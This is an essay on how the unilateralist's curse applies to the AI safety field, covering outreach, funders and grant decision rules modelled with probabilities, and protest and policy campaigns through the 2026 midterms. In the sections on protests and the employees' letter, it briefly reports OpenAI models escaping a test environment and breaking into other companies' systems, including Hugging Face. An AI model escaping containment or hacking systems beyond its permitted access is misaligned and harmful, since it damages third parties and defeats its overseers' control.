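Training programs for newcomers publish more data, but about their own participants. ARENA, a technical course in London, had 27 in-person participants in September and early October 2025, and they rated their enjoyment at 8.9 out of 10 on average. Its criteria for success are finding good people, teaching them machine learning skills, connecting them with the AI safety community and speeding up their move into the field. These aims are reasonable for a course but don't cover effects on outsiders. Schmied lists talent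 pipelines among the ways safety work might accelerate AI, since companies building more powerful systems can also use people with these skills. To find out how often that happens, a course would need to follow its graduates for several years and count those who went into capabilities work.

### *Superintelligence* and the founding of OpenAI

Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, which warned about machines far more capable than people, is the best-known piece of AI safety outreach that may have backfired. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in Transformer, states that the book partially motivated the founding of OpenAI. Schmied claims more broadly that AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither source supports its claim with a founder's account or a document from the time. Such influence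 is still plausible, because someone who expects very powerful AI and distrusts others likely to build it has a motive to build it first.

Confirming that influence wouldn't show that the book did net harm. It may have motivated the founders, but they might have gone ahead without it. DeepMind began in 2010, before Bostrom's book appeared, so people were already starting companies to build general AI. People in the field disagree about OpenAI's effect. Some of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* thought that supporting the leading AI companies had helped set off a race, but OpenAI also employs safety researchers, and no one knows how the race would have gone without the company. The book also spread concern. *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions* describes an article in which the Chinese scientists Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen and their colleagues based their summary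 of possible approaches to alignment on the book.

The book may have been an instance of the unilateralist's curse. Transformer describes a field that deliberately stayed quiet for fear that public attention would start a race toward superintelligence. If others had considered writing a popular book and decided against it for that reason, then Bostrom, who had circulated his working paper on the curse a year earlier, was the most optimistic of several potential authors. But Transformer names nobody who held back in this way. It also argues that the field's silence itself did damage by leaving the public debate to industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalized individuals.

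Schmied lists eight ways AI safety efforts might do more harm than good, including their effect on AI companies. Schmied still sees perhaps a 60% chance that these efforts have done more good than harm so far, but admits that it would take little to change that estimate.

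## New organizations and the people who fund them

Founding an organization usually takes more people than writing a book or emailing a mathematician. Someone can decide alone to open a research group, a training program or an incubator (which helps other people found organizations), but they need a funder and usually a colleague willing to leave another job. Each person they approach might notice if the idea is bad.

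### When two people have to agree

The basic formula gives the chance that at least one actor misjudges a harmful initiative. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* extends the curse to cases in which nobody can start an initiative alone but any two actors can start it together. The chance of a start is then whatever remains after subtracting the chance that nobody makes the mistake and the chance that exactly one actor does:

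P = 1 − (1 − p)^N − Np(1 − p)^(N−1).

If ten actors independently assess a training program with a true value of −1, each has about a 16% chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that none of them approves is 17.8%, and the chance that exactly one does is 33.5%. The program therefore has a 49% chance of going ahead if it needs two approvals, compared with 82% if it needs one and 20% if it needs three.

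This protection rarely blocks a good program. Among ten actors, a program with a true value of +1 would fail to get two supporters only about once in two million cases. But the protection weakens as the field grows, and with twenty actors the chance that at least two wrongly approve the harmful program is 85%.

The formula treats the actors as interchangeable, but founders and funders do different jobs. Suppose ten people could found the harmful program but only one funder could pay for it. The program starts only if at least one founder misjudges it (an 82% chance) and the funder does too (16%), so the chance of a start is 13%. With ten funders, any of whom could pay, the chance rises to 68%. The need for money is thus a strong check on founders when there is only one funder, but becomes weak as the number of funders grows.

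These figures assume that everyone judges independently. In practice, founders look for colleagues who like the idea, and they write the application that the funder reads. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least two of ten actors misjudge the program is about 35%, compared with 54% for at least one. A second person still helps, but less than if they had judged the idea independently.

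The check is also weaker when the idea comes from the funder. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) describes two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, where "active" grantmaking can mean writing a proposal for a new organization and pitching it to possible founders. Project Tailwind, Coefficient's September 2026 call for founders, listed initiatives Coefficient wanted to fund. A founder who takes up one of these ideas may still spot a flaw, but has less reason to look for one when a funder with a large staff has already approved the idea.

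### When nine funders refuse

Funders can be unilateralists too, because one funder can pay for a program that the others have refused. If ten funders independently consider the harmful program and each follows the naive rule, the chance that at least one pays for it is again 82%.

According to a volunteer grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, several donors told one of the fund's managers that they had paid for projects because they were confident the fund would do so, and they could do it faster. The manager looked into these grants and found that the fund had already rejected some of the projects.

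*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, a 2026 post of advice for new grantmakers, warns that when a project depends on one funder because everyone else declined to pay for it, the others may have known something that funder doesn't. The post recommends asking them. It also calls it uncooperative to wait and fund only projects that everyone else has rejected.

Most refusals have reasons other than expected harm, though. The Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker wrote that projects usually failed because the expected results didn't justify the cost. Hazell regularly saw Coefficient reject or delay plausibly good proposals because it had too few staff to evaluate them. A tenth funder therefore needs to know how many of the nine who refused expected the project to do harm. If the nine only thought it was poor value, the tenth is mostly risking its own money.

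A funder who backs a project that others have doubts about is sometimes right. *Our grantmaking process*, by the managers of the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, says that their team was the first to fund Robert Miles's explainer videos on AI safety, through the Long-Term Future Fund, when other funders were skeptical of technical communication outside papers and dense blog posts. The managers count it among their better grants and say that his work has reached hundreds of thousands of new people. In another case, a Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker was still investigating worrying signs in an applicant's history when a different funder paid for the project, apparently without the same checks. The grantmaker later followed up and was reasonably sure that none of the worries had come true.

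How much these exceptions matter depends on how good the best projects are and how bad the worst are. A reader replying to the grantmaker gave two examples, each with 100 projects. If one project is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest do nothing, a donor who funds them all does 600 units of net good. If two are worth +1,000 each, three are worth −1,000 each and the rest do nothing, the donor does 1,000 units of net harm. The reader thought the first example was closer to the truth, but neither is based on data.

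### Sharing refusals

The obvious remedy is for funders to tell one another what they have refused and why. The Long-Term Future Fund grantmaker said funders often don't because some of the information is confidential, writing up reasons takes time, and applicants might stay away if they expected criticism of them to spread. Published refusals could also start a cascade in which later funders copy the first one's judgment.

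Participants in *Discussion about AI safety funding* considered a shared database of applications. One feared that it would attract risk-taking entrepreneurs who would fund projects without worrying about the damage. He suggested that a trusted third party keep a record of rejected proposals instead. A funder could ask the third party about a project, and it would put the funder in touch with whoever had rejected that project. This would help funders who want to check, but a reckless donor could still fund a project without asking.

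Sharing refusals can also go too far. If ten funders each treat a single refusal as decisive, any one of them can veto a project. A project with a true value of +1 would then go unfunded 82% of the time, because at least one of the ten would probably underrate it enough to refuse it. The reasons behind a refusal are more useful than the refusal itself, since the next funder can check whether they still apply.

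### When one objector can stop a good project

In the blocking case, any one actor can stop an initiative, and good initiatives are stopped too often. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this case is formally equivalent to the original curse with the sign reversed. Their examples include the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

Suppose a committee of five considers a research group with a true value of +1, and each member has about a 16% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. If any member can block the grant, the group's chance of being funded is 0.84^5, or about 42%. A harmful group with a true value of −1 would be funded only about once in 10,000 cases, because all five members would have to misjudge it.

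A funder can give outside experts an effective veto without writing one into its rules. In 2022 one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers said that it generally funded a project if at least one manager was excited about it, and set a high bar for another manager to block it. But for projects in policy and biosecurity, it often asked one or two outside experts and probably wouldn't go ahead if an expert was negative. Suppose any one of five managers can champion a project, but two experts must both approve it. The model then gives a 29% chance that the fund refuses a project with a true value of +1, even though almost every such project would have a champion. A critic of the fund had similarly argued that if different advisers veto different things, the bar can end up much higher than any one of them intended.

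Organizations that later do well can be easy to block when they are small. The program that became MATS was a side project by Stanford students when Coefficient first funded it in 2019, with a grant of $250,000. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Hazell quotes Coefficient's chief executive, who uses MATS as an example of an important grantee that didn't look like one at first. This is a success story chosen by the funder, and it doesn't show how many similar projects failed. Still, a committee that required unanimous approval could easily have missed MATS.

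### Comparing the ways to decide

The table applies the model to several ways of deciding on a grant. The harmful project has a true value of −1 and the good one +1, and everyone judges independently.

| Who decides | Chance of funding the harmful project | Chance of refusing the good one |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 16% | 16% |
| Two people who must both agree | 2.5% | 29% |
| Ten regrantors, any of whom can pay | 82% | almost zero |
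| A committee of five, by majority | 3% | 3% |
| Ten such committees, any of which can pay | 27% | almost zero |
| A committee of five, each with a veto | 0.01% | 58% |

A majority vote does well on both errors. The Center on Long-Term Risk's CLR Fund, which supports research on risks of extreme suffering, decides by a simple majority of its managers. But good rules within each fund don't remove the curse across funds, because an applicant rejected by one can apply to another. With ten careful committees, at least one of them still funds the harmful project 27% of the time.

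A single large funder avoids that problem, but if it wrongly rejects applicants, they have nowhere else to go. At Coefficient, a grantmaker investigates a proposal and then must persuade senior colleagues. This resembles the second row of the table, except that the colleagues rely on the grantmaker's write-up and so aren't independent. Donors may also have firm preferences about what not to support. If the funder is mistaken about a whole type of work, it will probably refuse every project of that type for the same reason, whereas in the table, errors on different projects are independent.

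Regrantors are individuals who can give away someone else's money on their own judgment. They act quickly, and together they rarely miss a good project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls its regrantors Speculators and has about forty of them. If all forty considered the same seriously harmful project (true value −2) and followed the naive rule, the chance that at least one would fund it would be 60%, compared with 21% for ten. In October 2026 the fund withdrew a recommended grant because of the recipient's public statements, but a Speculator's earlier grant had already been paid out.

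Lightcone Commons, a newer platform that runs joint rounds for several donors, has a partial safeguard against the curse. According to Manifund, its "direct grantors" can make immediate grants alone and are repaid from whatever the next round allocates to the same project. They may not get the money back if they misjudge what the other evaluators will support, so they have a reason to consider those evaluators' views first.

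The AI Risk Mitigation Fund evaluates applications by averaging its managers' scores. One manager investigates an application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers may add their own scores. To be funded, a project needs an average above a threshold, which is probably between 2.5 and 3. If one of five managers gives +5 and the others give +1, the average is 1.8 and the project is rejected. If four give +4 and the fifth gives −5, the average is 2.2 and the project is also rejected. One manager's enthusiasm is therefore not enough to fund a project the others are lukewarm about, though one strong objection can sometimes block a project the others like a lot.

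*Our grantmaking process* gives a reason for leaning this way. A venture capitalist can lose only the money invested, whereas a bad grant can do harm. The managers worry most about work that speeds up AI progress or makes dangerous AI look safe. Yet they also want to back projects that will probably fail but could achieve a great deal, and those projects may have trouble getting a high average score. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* deals with this by separating grants that waste money from grants that do harm. In the comments, its author suggests funding any small project that looks great if it's hard to imagine regretting it much more than burning the money. That rule seems reasonable for a $5,000 experiment but poor for an organization that will represent the field to outsiders.

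The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round shows how much confusion a veto can cause. The fund's panel of outside organizations can only advise, but earlier messages had wrongly said it could approve or veto grants. In September the chief executive of the company that runs the fund admitted that the round's process had caused delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some applications the evaluators wanted to fund had not gone through. If any one of nine advisers could block a project with a true value of +1, the project would fail 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% if blocking it took five objections.

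Members of such a panel may also have conflicts of interest. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, is one of the four members the fund has named, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists the fund among FAR.AI's principal supporters. Established organizations know the field well, but they may compete for money and staff with the newcomers they are judging. Nothing suggests that FAR.AI misused its position, and purely advisory opinions limit the damage any member could do.

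### How funding changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026 the field gained money and new ways to give it out. The Survival and Flourishing Fund ran its rounds for Jaan Tallinn alone until 2026, when Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors, joined him. The fund recommended $63 million in its main round, about double its total for 2025, and Moskovitz is providing $29 million of it. The combined budget of the fund's Speculators has grown from $4 million when the program started to about $20 million.

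Lightcone Commons launched in July 2026, expects to grant about $45 million in its first round, and wants to run a round every month. In August the Long-Term Future Fund announced that it was closing and would distribute most of its remaining money through that first round. A smaller fund, the Transformative AI Fund, has succeeded it. Lightcone also imports applications from other platforms, so one application can now reach more funders without extra work by the founder.

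These funders are closely connected. Tallinn and Moskovitz are also the largest named donors to Lightcone's first round, and one of the round's fifteen evaluators runs the Transformative AI Fund. The curse depends more on the number of independent judgments than on the number of funding sources, and evaluators may disagree even when they spend the same person's money. Manifund also found that the biggest funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and the growth has so far come mainly from people who already know one another.

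TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reported in September 2026 that Coefficient's chief executive expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The forecast covers giving to all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Even a small part of that money could bring in many donors who have never discussed a grant with the existing funders.

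The number of people checking proposals has not kept up. In March 2026 Hazell estimated, with low confidence, that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants, and expected them to direct more than $1 billion that year. That is about $17 million to $33 million each. Overstretched grantmakers can more often fund bad projects and reject good ones, because they have less time to find a hidden problem in a confident application or the promise in a clumsy one. Hiring more grantmakers would reduce both errors, provided that they work together, since each one who decides independently adds another chance for a bad project to be funded.

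*Issues with centralised grantmaking*, a forum discussion of whether the wider effective altruism movement relied on too few funders, makes the related point that coordination among grantmakers depends on how much they talk to each other as well as on how many there are. A field could therefore have many funders, so that an applicant misjudged by one could try another, without each new donor having to repeat the others' investigations.

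### A dispute over taking up the space

A new organization may do useful work and still leave the field worse off if it keeps a better one from starting. Suppose it would do 3 units of good but discourage a stronger team that would have done 5. If the stronger team had a 40% chance of appearing otherwise, the new organization's expected net effect is 3 − (0.4 × 5) = +1. If the chance was 80%, it is 3 − (0.8 × 5) = −1. People who agree about the quality of both teams can therefore disagree about whether to fund the first, because they estimate this chance differently.

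Funders and applicants argued about this in 2022, after a policy advocate in Britain complained that the Long-Term Future Fund almost never paid for new policy organizations. The fund had rejected all five applicants he knew of, including three groups that wanted to start something like a think tank, though he thought all five looked competent. Some applicants said they were told that an anonymous person had vetoed their project, or that it was too risky, with no explanation of the risk.

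The fund's head replied that it regularly supported policy research but had a much higher bar for projects that dealt directly with policymakers. The fund had made about three such grants in the past year, two of them to new projects. One of her reasons was that once a new group existed, later and perhaps better groups might feel they had to work through it. She also set a higher bar for organizations than for other projects, because an organization tends to last even if the fund later decides it isn't worth supporting.

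Another commenter doubted that there was a single space to take up. He argued that policymakers already hear from lobbyists, think tanks and officials, and would hardly notice one more group. The fund's head answered that the problem was mainly how other people concerned about the long-term future would react. They might assume that someone had the subject covered, or find it awkward to set up a rival, which she had seen happen with other projects.

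Her account is plausible, and it fits the reports of people who didn't start a local group because one already existed. But it justifies a refusal only if a better team is likely to come along, and she named no policy group that had been deterred in this way. The advocate pointed out that waiting has downsides too, such as missing the brief period when a crisis like COVID makes officials receptive. He also worried that the Long-Term Future Fund was itself deterring other funders, who would stay out of policy because they assumed the fund was covering it.

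Besides crowding out, the fund's head and the advocate disagreed about the quality of the policy proposals. The fund's head said the projects she remembered rejecting hadn't seemed to have much upside anyway, because their proposals weren't very good. The advocate thought there were plenty of good proposals, and that funders and policy people had different ideas about managing risk. Funders preferred very senior founders they knew well, while policy people thought senior figures often brought political baggage and that a careful plan mattered more.

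One of the five rejected groups later got money from FTX, so the fund's refusal didn't determine whether that group would go ahead. Neither side reported whether the group crowded anyone out.

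## Policy and public campaigns

Starting a public campaign takes less permission than starting a think tank. PauseAI began in 2023 when Joep Meindertsma opened a Discord server, and only a handful of people came to its first protest that May. But a campaign can affect other groups more than most new organizations do, because it addresses the voters, journalists and legislators the whole field is trying to persuade.

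### How one campaign affects the rest

Few legislators know the field well enough to tell its members apart. Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that people will blame anything called AI safety for a movement's worst excesses. Most of the field's discussion happens out of public view, so a protest may be all an outsider has seen of it. Opponents have good reason to encourage this confusion between groups. According to Leicht, senior officials in the Trump administration were already watching where safety money went, and readily dismissed advocates linked to the major funders.

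Suppose ten groups each have a 5% chance of a serious public embarrassment in a given year. If legislators treat the ten as one body instead of judging them separately, each group's risk rises from 5% to 40%, the chance that at least one of the ten will embarrass them all. A careful group can reduce its own 5% but can't do much about the risk from the other nine.

PauseAI shares its name with an organization it does not control. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 funding appeal by Da Rui and Fournes, points out that PauseAI US is a separate organization with different leaders. One commenter replied that whatever either organization does will reflect on the other, and that disclaimers would not change this without a new name. Another commenter objected to what they saw as vicious personal attacks by the director of PauseAI US on the commenter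 and others in the field. They refused to give money to PauseAI US while she was associated with it, or to PauseAI while it kept the same name and, in the commenter's view, played down how closely the two were once linked. A third reader thought the director's confrontational posts were probably useful. PauseAI can withdraw its brand from a national chapter that breaks its rules, but it has no such power over PauseAI US or Stop AI.

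Partisanship may be harder to reverse than embarrassment. Once one party adopts a cause, politicians in the other suffer politically for supporting it, and a group that stayed neutral can't make the cause nonpartisan again by itself. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes an organizer at PauseAI US who used to work on environmental policy. He said climate change had become polarized in the United States and that AI campaigners must avoid this "at all costs".

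A failed bill can also limit what later bills attempt. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, state senator Scott Wiener's safety bill for the largest AI models. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its sponsors. Several AI companies opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law by Wiener that relied mainly on disclosure. The veto probably made the second bill more modest, but that bill may have passed partly because supporters of the first had learned what Newsom would accept.

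### Leicht's argument and the replies

Leicht objects to deliberately building a popular AI safety movement. He starts from the premise that complicated arguments about losing control of AI haven't caught on as a political platform, so organizers will have to make very simple claims and appeal to worries people already have, about jobs, the environment, inequality or technology companies in general.

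His critics mostly accept this. Transformer reports a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. It concludes that the field should join a coalition because it won't get existential risk into legislation alone. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that the protests that matter will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He sees these issues as symptoms of a few unaccountable companies gaining enormous power, which also worries people concerned about extinction.

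Leicht next argues that useful policy demands keep changing, while movements can't easily change theirs. He thinks that if campaigners had organized around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a legal threshold at 10^25 computing operations used in training, their demand would be basically unworkable today. Members who joined for one demand may see a new one as betrayal. As an example, he says the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with very different motives around a single policy but couldn't move them on to another issue. However, Nigel Farage later rebuilt much of that coalition around immigration, which weakens the example.

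Da Rui and Fournes agree that a movement needs one clear demand. They describe a pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and say PauseAI would back a better one if it emerged. But they are describing what the leaders would do, and Leicht is worried about the members. The problem may still be less serious for PauseAI than for a group campaigning on technical details, because a demand for an international treaty to pause the most advanced development is general enough to outlast any particular computing threshold.

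Leicht also argues that an AI safety movement can't tell whether it is succeeding. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see the number of deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Some apparent victories, such as companies keeping their most advanced models for internal use, might even be harmful. Without a measure of progress, he expects the movement to drift toward more popular causes, and politicians to satisfy it with laws that regulate AI without making it much safer.

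PauseAI has tried to prevent drift with a charter, a code of conduct, shared messages and the revocable brand license. Its own volunteers take the risk of drift seriously. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances about AI, though the group keeps extinction at the center of its meetings with politicians. Some people in the field fear that industry could take over a large movement and use it to entrench the leading companies. A commenter on the PauseAI appeal answered that any attempt at regulation has to build political will that someone else could capture. This seems right, but outsiders have fewer ways to capture a private negotiation with officials than a mass-membership movement.

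Leicht's point most relevant to the unilateralist's curse is that funded campaigns can damage support that already exists. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to strike a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht credits opposition on the populist right, voiced by figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, and argues that it worked because senators believed it was spontaneous. If safety funders had spent the previous year organizing those voters, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the opposition as manufactured. Advocates of a movement told him that votes count whatever prompted them. He replied that legislators care about an anti-AI group of 5,000 voters as a sign of what many more people think, not for its own votes, and that a group assembled by funders is weak evidence of wider opinion.

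McCoy answers that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that organize will shape the laws. Da Rui and Fournes add that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at their Brussels conference in February 2026 but said she needed more public support. Neither side has much evidence here. Leicht's case depends on how one vote would have gone if its history had been different, and PauseAI's depends largely on one politician's remark at an event PauseAI had organized.

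Finally, Leicht expects protesters to damage the experts. Research on other movements suggests that a radical flank can help moderates, but he thinks this happens only when the public can clearly tell them apart, and AI safety groups often share funders. Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab told Transformer that radicals can either help or hurt moderates. Insulate Britain blocked major roads and was unpopular, but Social Change Lab credits it with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. The Center for AI Safety distanced itself from John Sherman, its director of public engagement, parting with him a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language.

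Leicht recommends narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as Encode, which has combined youth advocacy with legislation on child sexual abuse material. Any of these groups could still start a bad campaign without consulting the others, but outsiders would be less likely to blame the whole field for it. He admitted to Transformer that he has no solution to the wide gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else.

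### The pause protests

The protests resemble the model more closely than the other campaigns here. Many organizations could have taken AI risk to the public years ago but chose to work through researchers and officials. PauseAI went ahead without them, with less than $600,000 over three years. A protest of five people achieves little by itself, which fits the model less well, but a photograph of it can come to represent everyone concerned about AI. PauseAI reports that the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Guardian* and other newspapers have illustrated articles on public concern about AI with photographs of placards demanding a pause.

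People in the field objected to public campaigns. In the discussion *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, one participant described a video of protesters chanting that various AI companies "suck" and that their leaders are reckless, and called such protests juvenile and unlikely to build the necessary relationships. Leicht named PauseAI's growing campaigns as one of his warning signs. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by passionate people who understand the subject poorly, citing the dispute over data centers' water use. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that correcting the public on such points does the field more harm than good, because it makes safety advocates sound as if they think ordinary people are stupid.

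The protests went ahead anyway but have stayed small. About 300 people marched in London in February 2026, which PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest to date. A March protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. enikos.gr's *«Stop The AI Race»* reports that around 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 14 November, and that the organizers had announced rallies in about twenty cities. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that hundreds marched in London again after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July. Turnout in the two cities had still barely changed since early in the year.

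Most of the evidence for the campaign's benefits comes from PauseAI itself. Its British chapter wrote an open letter to Demis Hassabis that 60 policymakers signed. Press coverage of the letter revealed that Google DeepMind hadn't given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release. The company gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months later, though it may have already planned to. Eight members of the European Parliament attended the Brussels conference. Afterward Brando Benifei, one of the two members who had steered the EU's AI Act through the Parliament, suggested extending the act's code of practice toward restrictions on development beyond certain capability thresholds. These responses are encouraging, but none is a vote or a change in the law.

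In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. In April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years. PauseAI condemned both incidents, and Stop AI condemned violence after the first.

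Nobody has shown that protests made either incident more likely. Transformer argues that political organizing gives angry people a peaceful outlet, and that decades of climate activism haven't produced the violence one might expect if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalized people. Who is right may not matter for the field's reputation, though, because reports on the attack mentioned PauseAI after the suspect had used its server, and other safety groups had no say in that.

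The protests clearly took place in a unilateralist situation. They are an instance of the curse if they do net harm, but whether they do is unknown. The dispute is also partly moral. PauseAI US believes that advancing AI capabilities is morally wrong, and one of its staff extended this judgment to the sales and design teams at AI companies.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Far fewer people could have launched the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote it, were already among the best-known people arguing that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Leicht objected about two weeks before the book came out in September 2025, too late to stop it. He took the title as a first sign of how crude a popular movement's message would be, and advised policy organizations not to use the publicity.

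The book became a bestseller, and its title appeared on placards in San Francisco in November 2026. In February 2026 both authors met Senator Bernie Sanders at the institute's offices in Berkeley. Sanders has proposed a moratorium on data centers, and a reader of *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* pointed out that the bill would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws against existential risks from AI, among other things. The book may be part of why the bill mentions existential risks. But Sanders had long campaigned against billionaires and their influence, and he might have proposed a similar moratorium without meeting the authors.

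Sanders is also the kind of ally who worries Leicht. According to the same reply, Leicht claimed in a later essay that a pause appeals only to the more radical wings of both parties and will never appeal to centrist politicians. No survey seems to have measured whether the book changed public opinion, so any claim about its effect on centrists is a guess.

The book could still have done lasting harm on its own, because later campaigners inherit a famous slogan even if they don't want it. But so few people could have written it that the curse added little to that risk. The main danger was that two people with unusual reach had misjudged the public.

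### Bills and draft treaties

Any advocacy group can write a model law. In May 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a draft international agreement on AI patterned on the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The protesters in San Francisco on 14 November called on Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet the following week, to negotiate a similar treaty banning AI that surpasses human abilities.

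Drafting a treaty or bill has little effect unless governments take it up. A treaty needs several governments to agree, and even SB 1047 needed a legislator to introduce it, majorities in two chambers and a governor's signature. The curse is therefore a weak explanation for bad laws, since so many people have to make the same mistake. But one group and one friendly legislator are enough to provoke a backlash or a public defeat, which are the harms other advocates worry about.

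Legislators who write AI laws can face strong backlash. Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. Leading the Future, a political funding network backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and other technology figures, spent $8 million against him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, a rival group backed by Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, spent $15 million to help him. By contrast, Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won House seats in November with Public First's support. Three races are too few to separate the effect of sponsoring an AI bill from everything else about a candidate.

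### The employees' letter

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It didn't ask anyone to slow down immediately. Thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, attributes the wide support to this, to the use of "pace" rather than "pause", and to the decision not to spell out the worst dangers. People could sign even if they disagreed about how large the risk was or whether it was time to act.

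The letter was a joint action, and its signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of Anthropic's co-founders. Anyone could have published the same text online, but few people would have read it without those names. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly backed the idea. There is no sign of organized opposition within the field before the letter appeared, although the wider field had no formal chance to object.

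Requiring a thousand signatures would stop a seriously misguided letter but not a slightly misguided one. One count soon after publication found 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind division, which together were about 4% of the roughly 26,000 people LinkedIn listed as their employees. In the model, 16% of people wrongly approve an initiative with a true value of −1, so if all 26,000 had considered a mildly harmful letter, about 4,200 would have signed it. If the true value were −2, only about 600 would have signed.

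The real signatories were also not a random sample, and many of the other 96% may never have seen the text. Agreement among senior people at competing companies is better evidence than the number of signatures. Even so, Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, warned when he added his support that "a bad implementation can make things worse", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*. Many people can agree to ask for a set of tools and still disagree about how the government should use them.

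The letter's effect is unclear. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Altman said in an interview the same week that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development". But he was also responding to OpenAI's disclosure a week earlier that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. In September, the same week that Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", ten members of the House, seven Democrats and three Republicans, asked their leaders to take up AI safety legislation immediately. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that they cited incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and mentions neither the employees' letter nor any protest. These incidents may have influenced legislators more than any campaign did.

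### Partisanship after the midterms

By the November 2026 congressional elections, AI had become a major political issue. Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. In exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were crucial or a major factor in their vote. Democrats won control of Congress, which *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes partly to anger about data centers.

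The two AI funding networks had mixed results. Public First spent more than $63 million, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled. Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it was better at persuading voters. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI-funded groups changing tactics as they faced a bipartisan backlash. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks largely stopped directly supporting candidates in most general elections.

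These results don't fully support either side of the argument about a movement. Public concern survived a year of protests and publicity, although Leicht feared the campaigns might destroy it. But voters were reacting to data centers, jobs and billionaires' donations, and nothing suggests that small marches demanding a pause caused the change. Opponents can also easily question safety advocates' motives because Anthropic, an AI company, helped pay for Public First. An independent group that has never taken Anthropic's money may face the same charge.

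The issue has become more closely associated with the Democrats, though not exclusively. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, said the new majority must make it a top priority to protect Americans from "AI billionaires", and Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas. Republican Senator Josh Hawley has been investigating OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, and three Republicans signed the September letter. The partisan shift is hard to blame on AI safety campaigners, since Democratic candidates had their own reasons to run against unpopular technology companies and the president's donors.

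Campaigners can also add to partisan division over AI. On 20 October the group Irreplaceable held a national walkout to "freeze AI", and KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reported a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters that called on Congress for better regulation. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including Stop the AI Race, which campaigns on existential risk, and progressive organizations such as the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and Schools Drop ICE. Stop the AI Race may have gained a larger audience this way, and it didn't need permission from PauseAI US or anyone else. If Republicans come to see a pause as a Democratic cause, PauseAI US will find it harder to get meetings with them, even though it has tried to keep its own message bipartisan.

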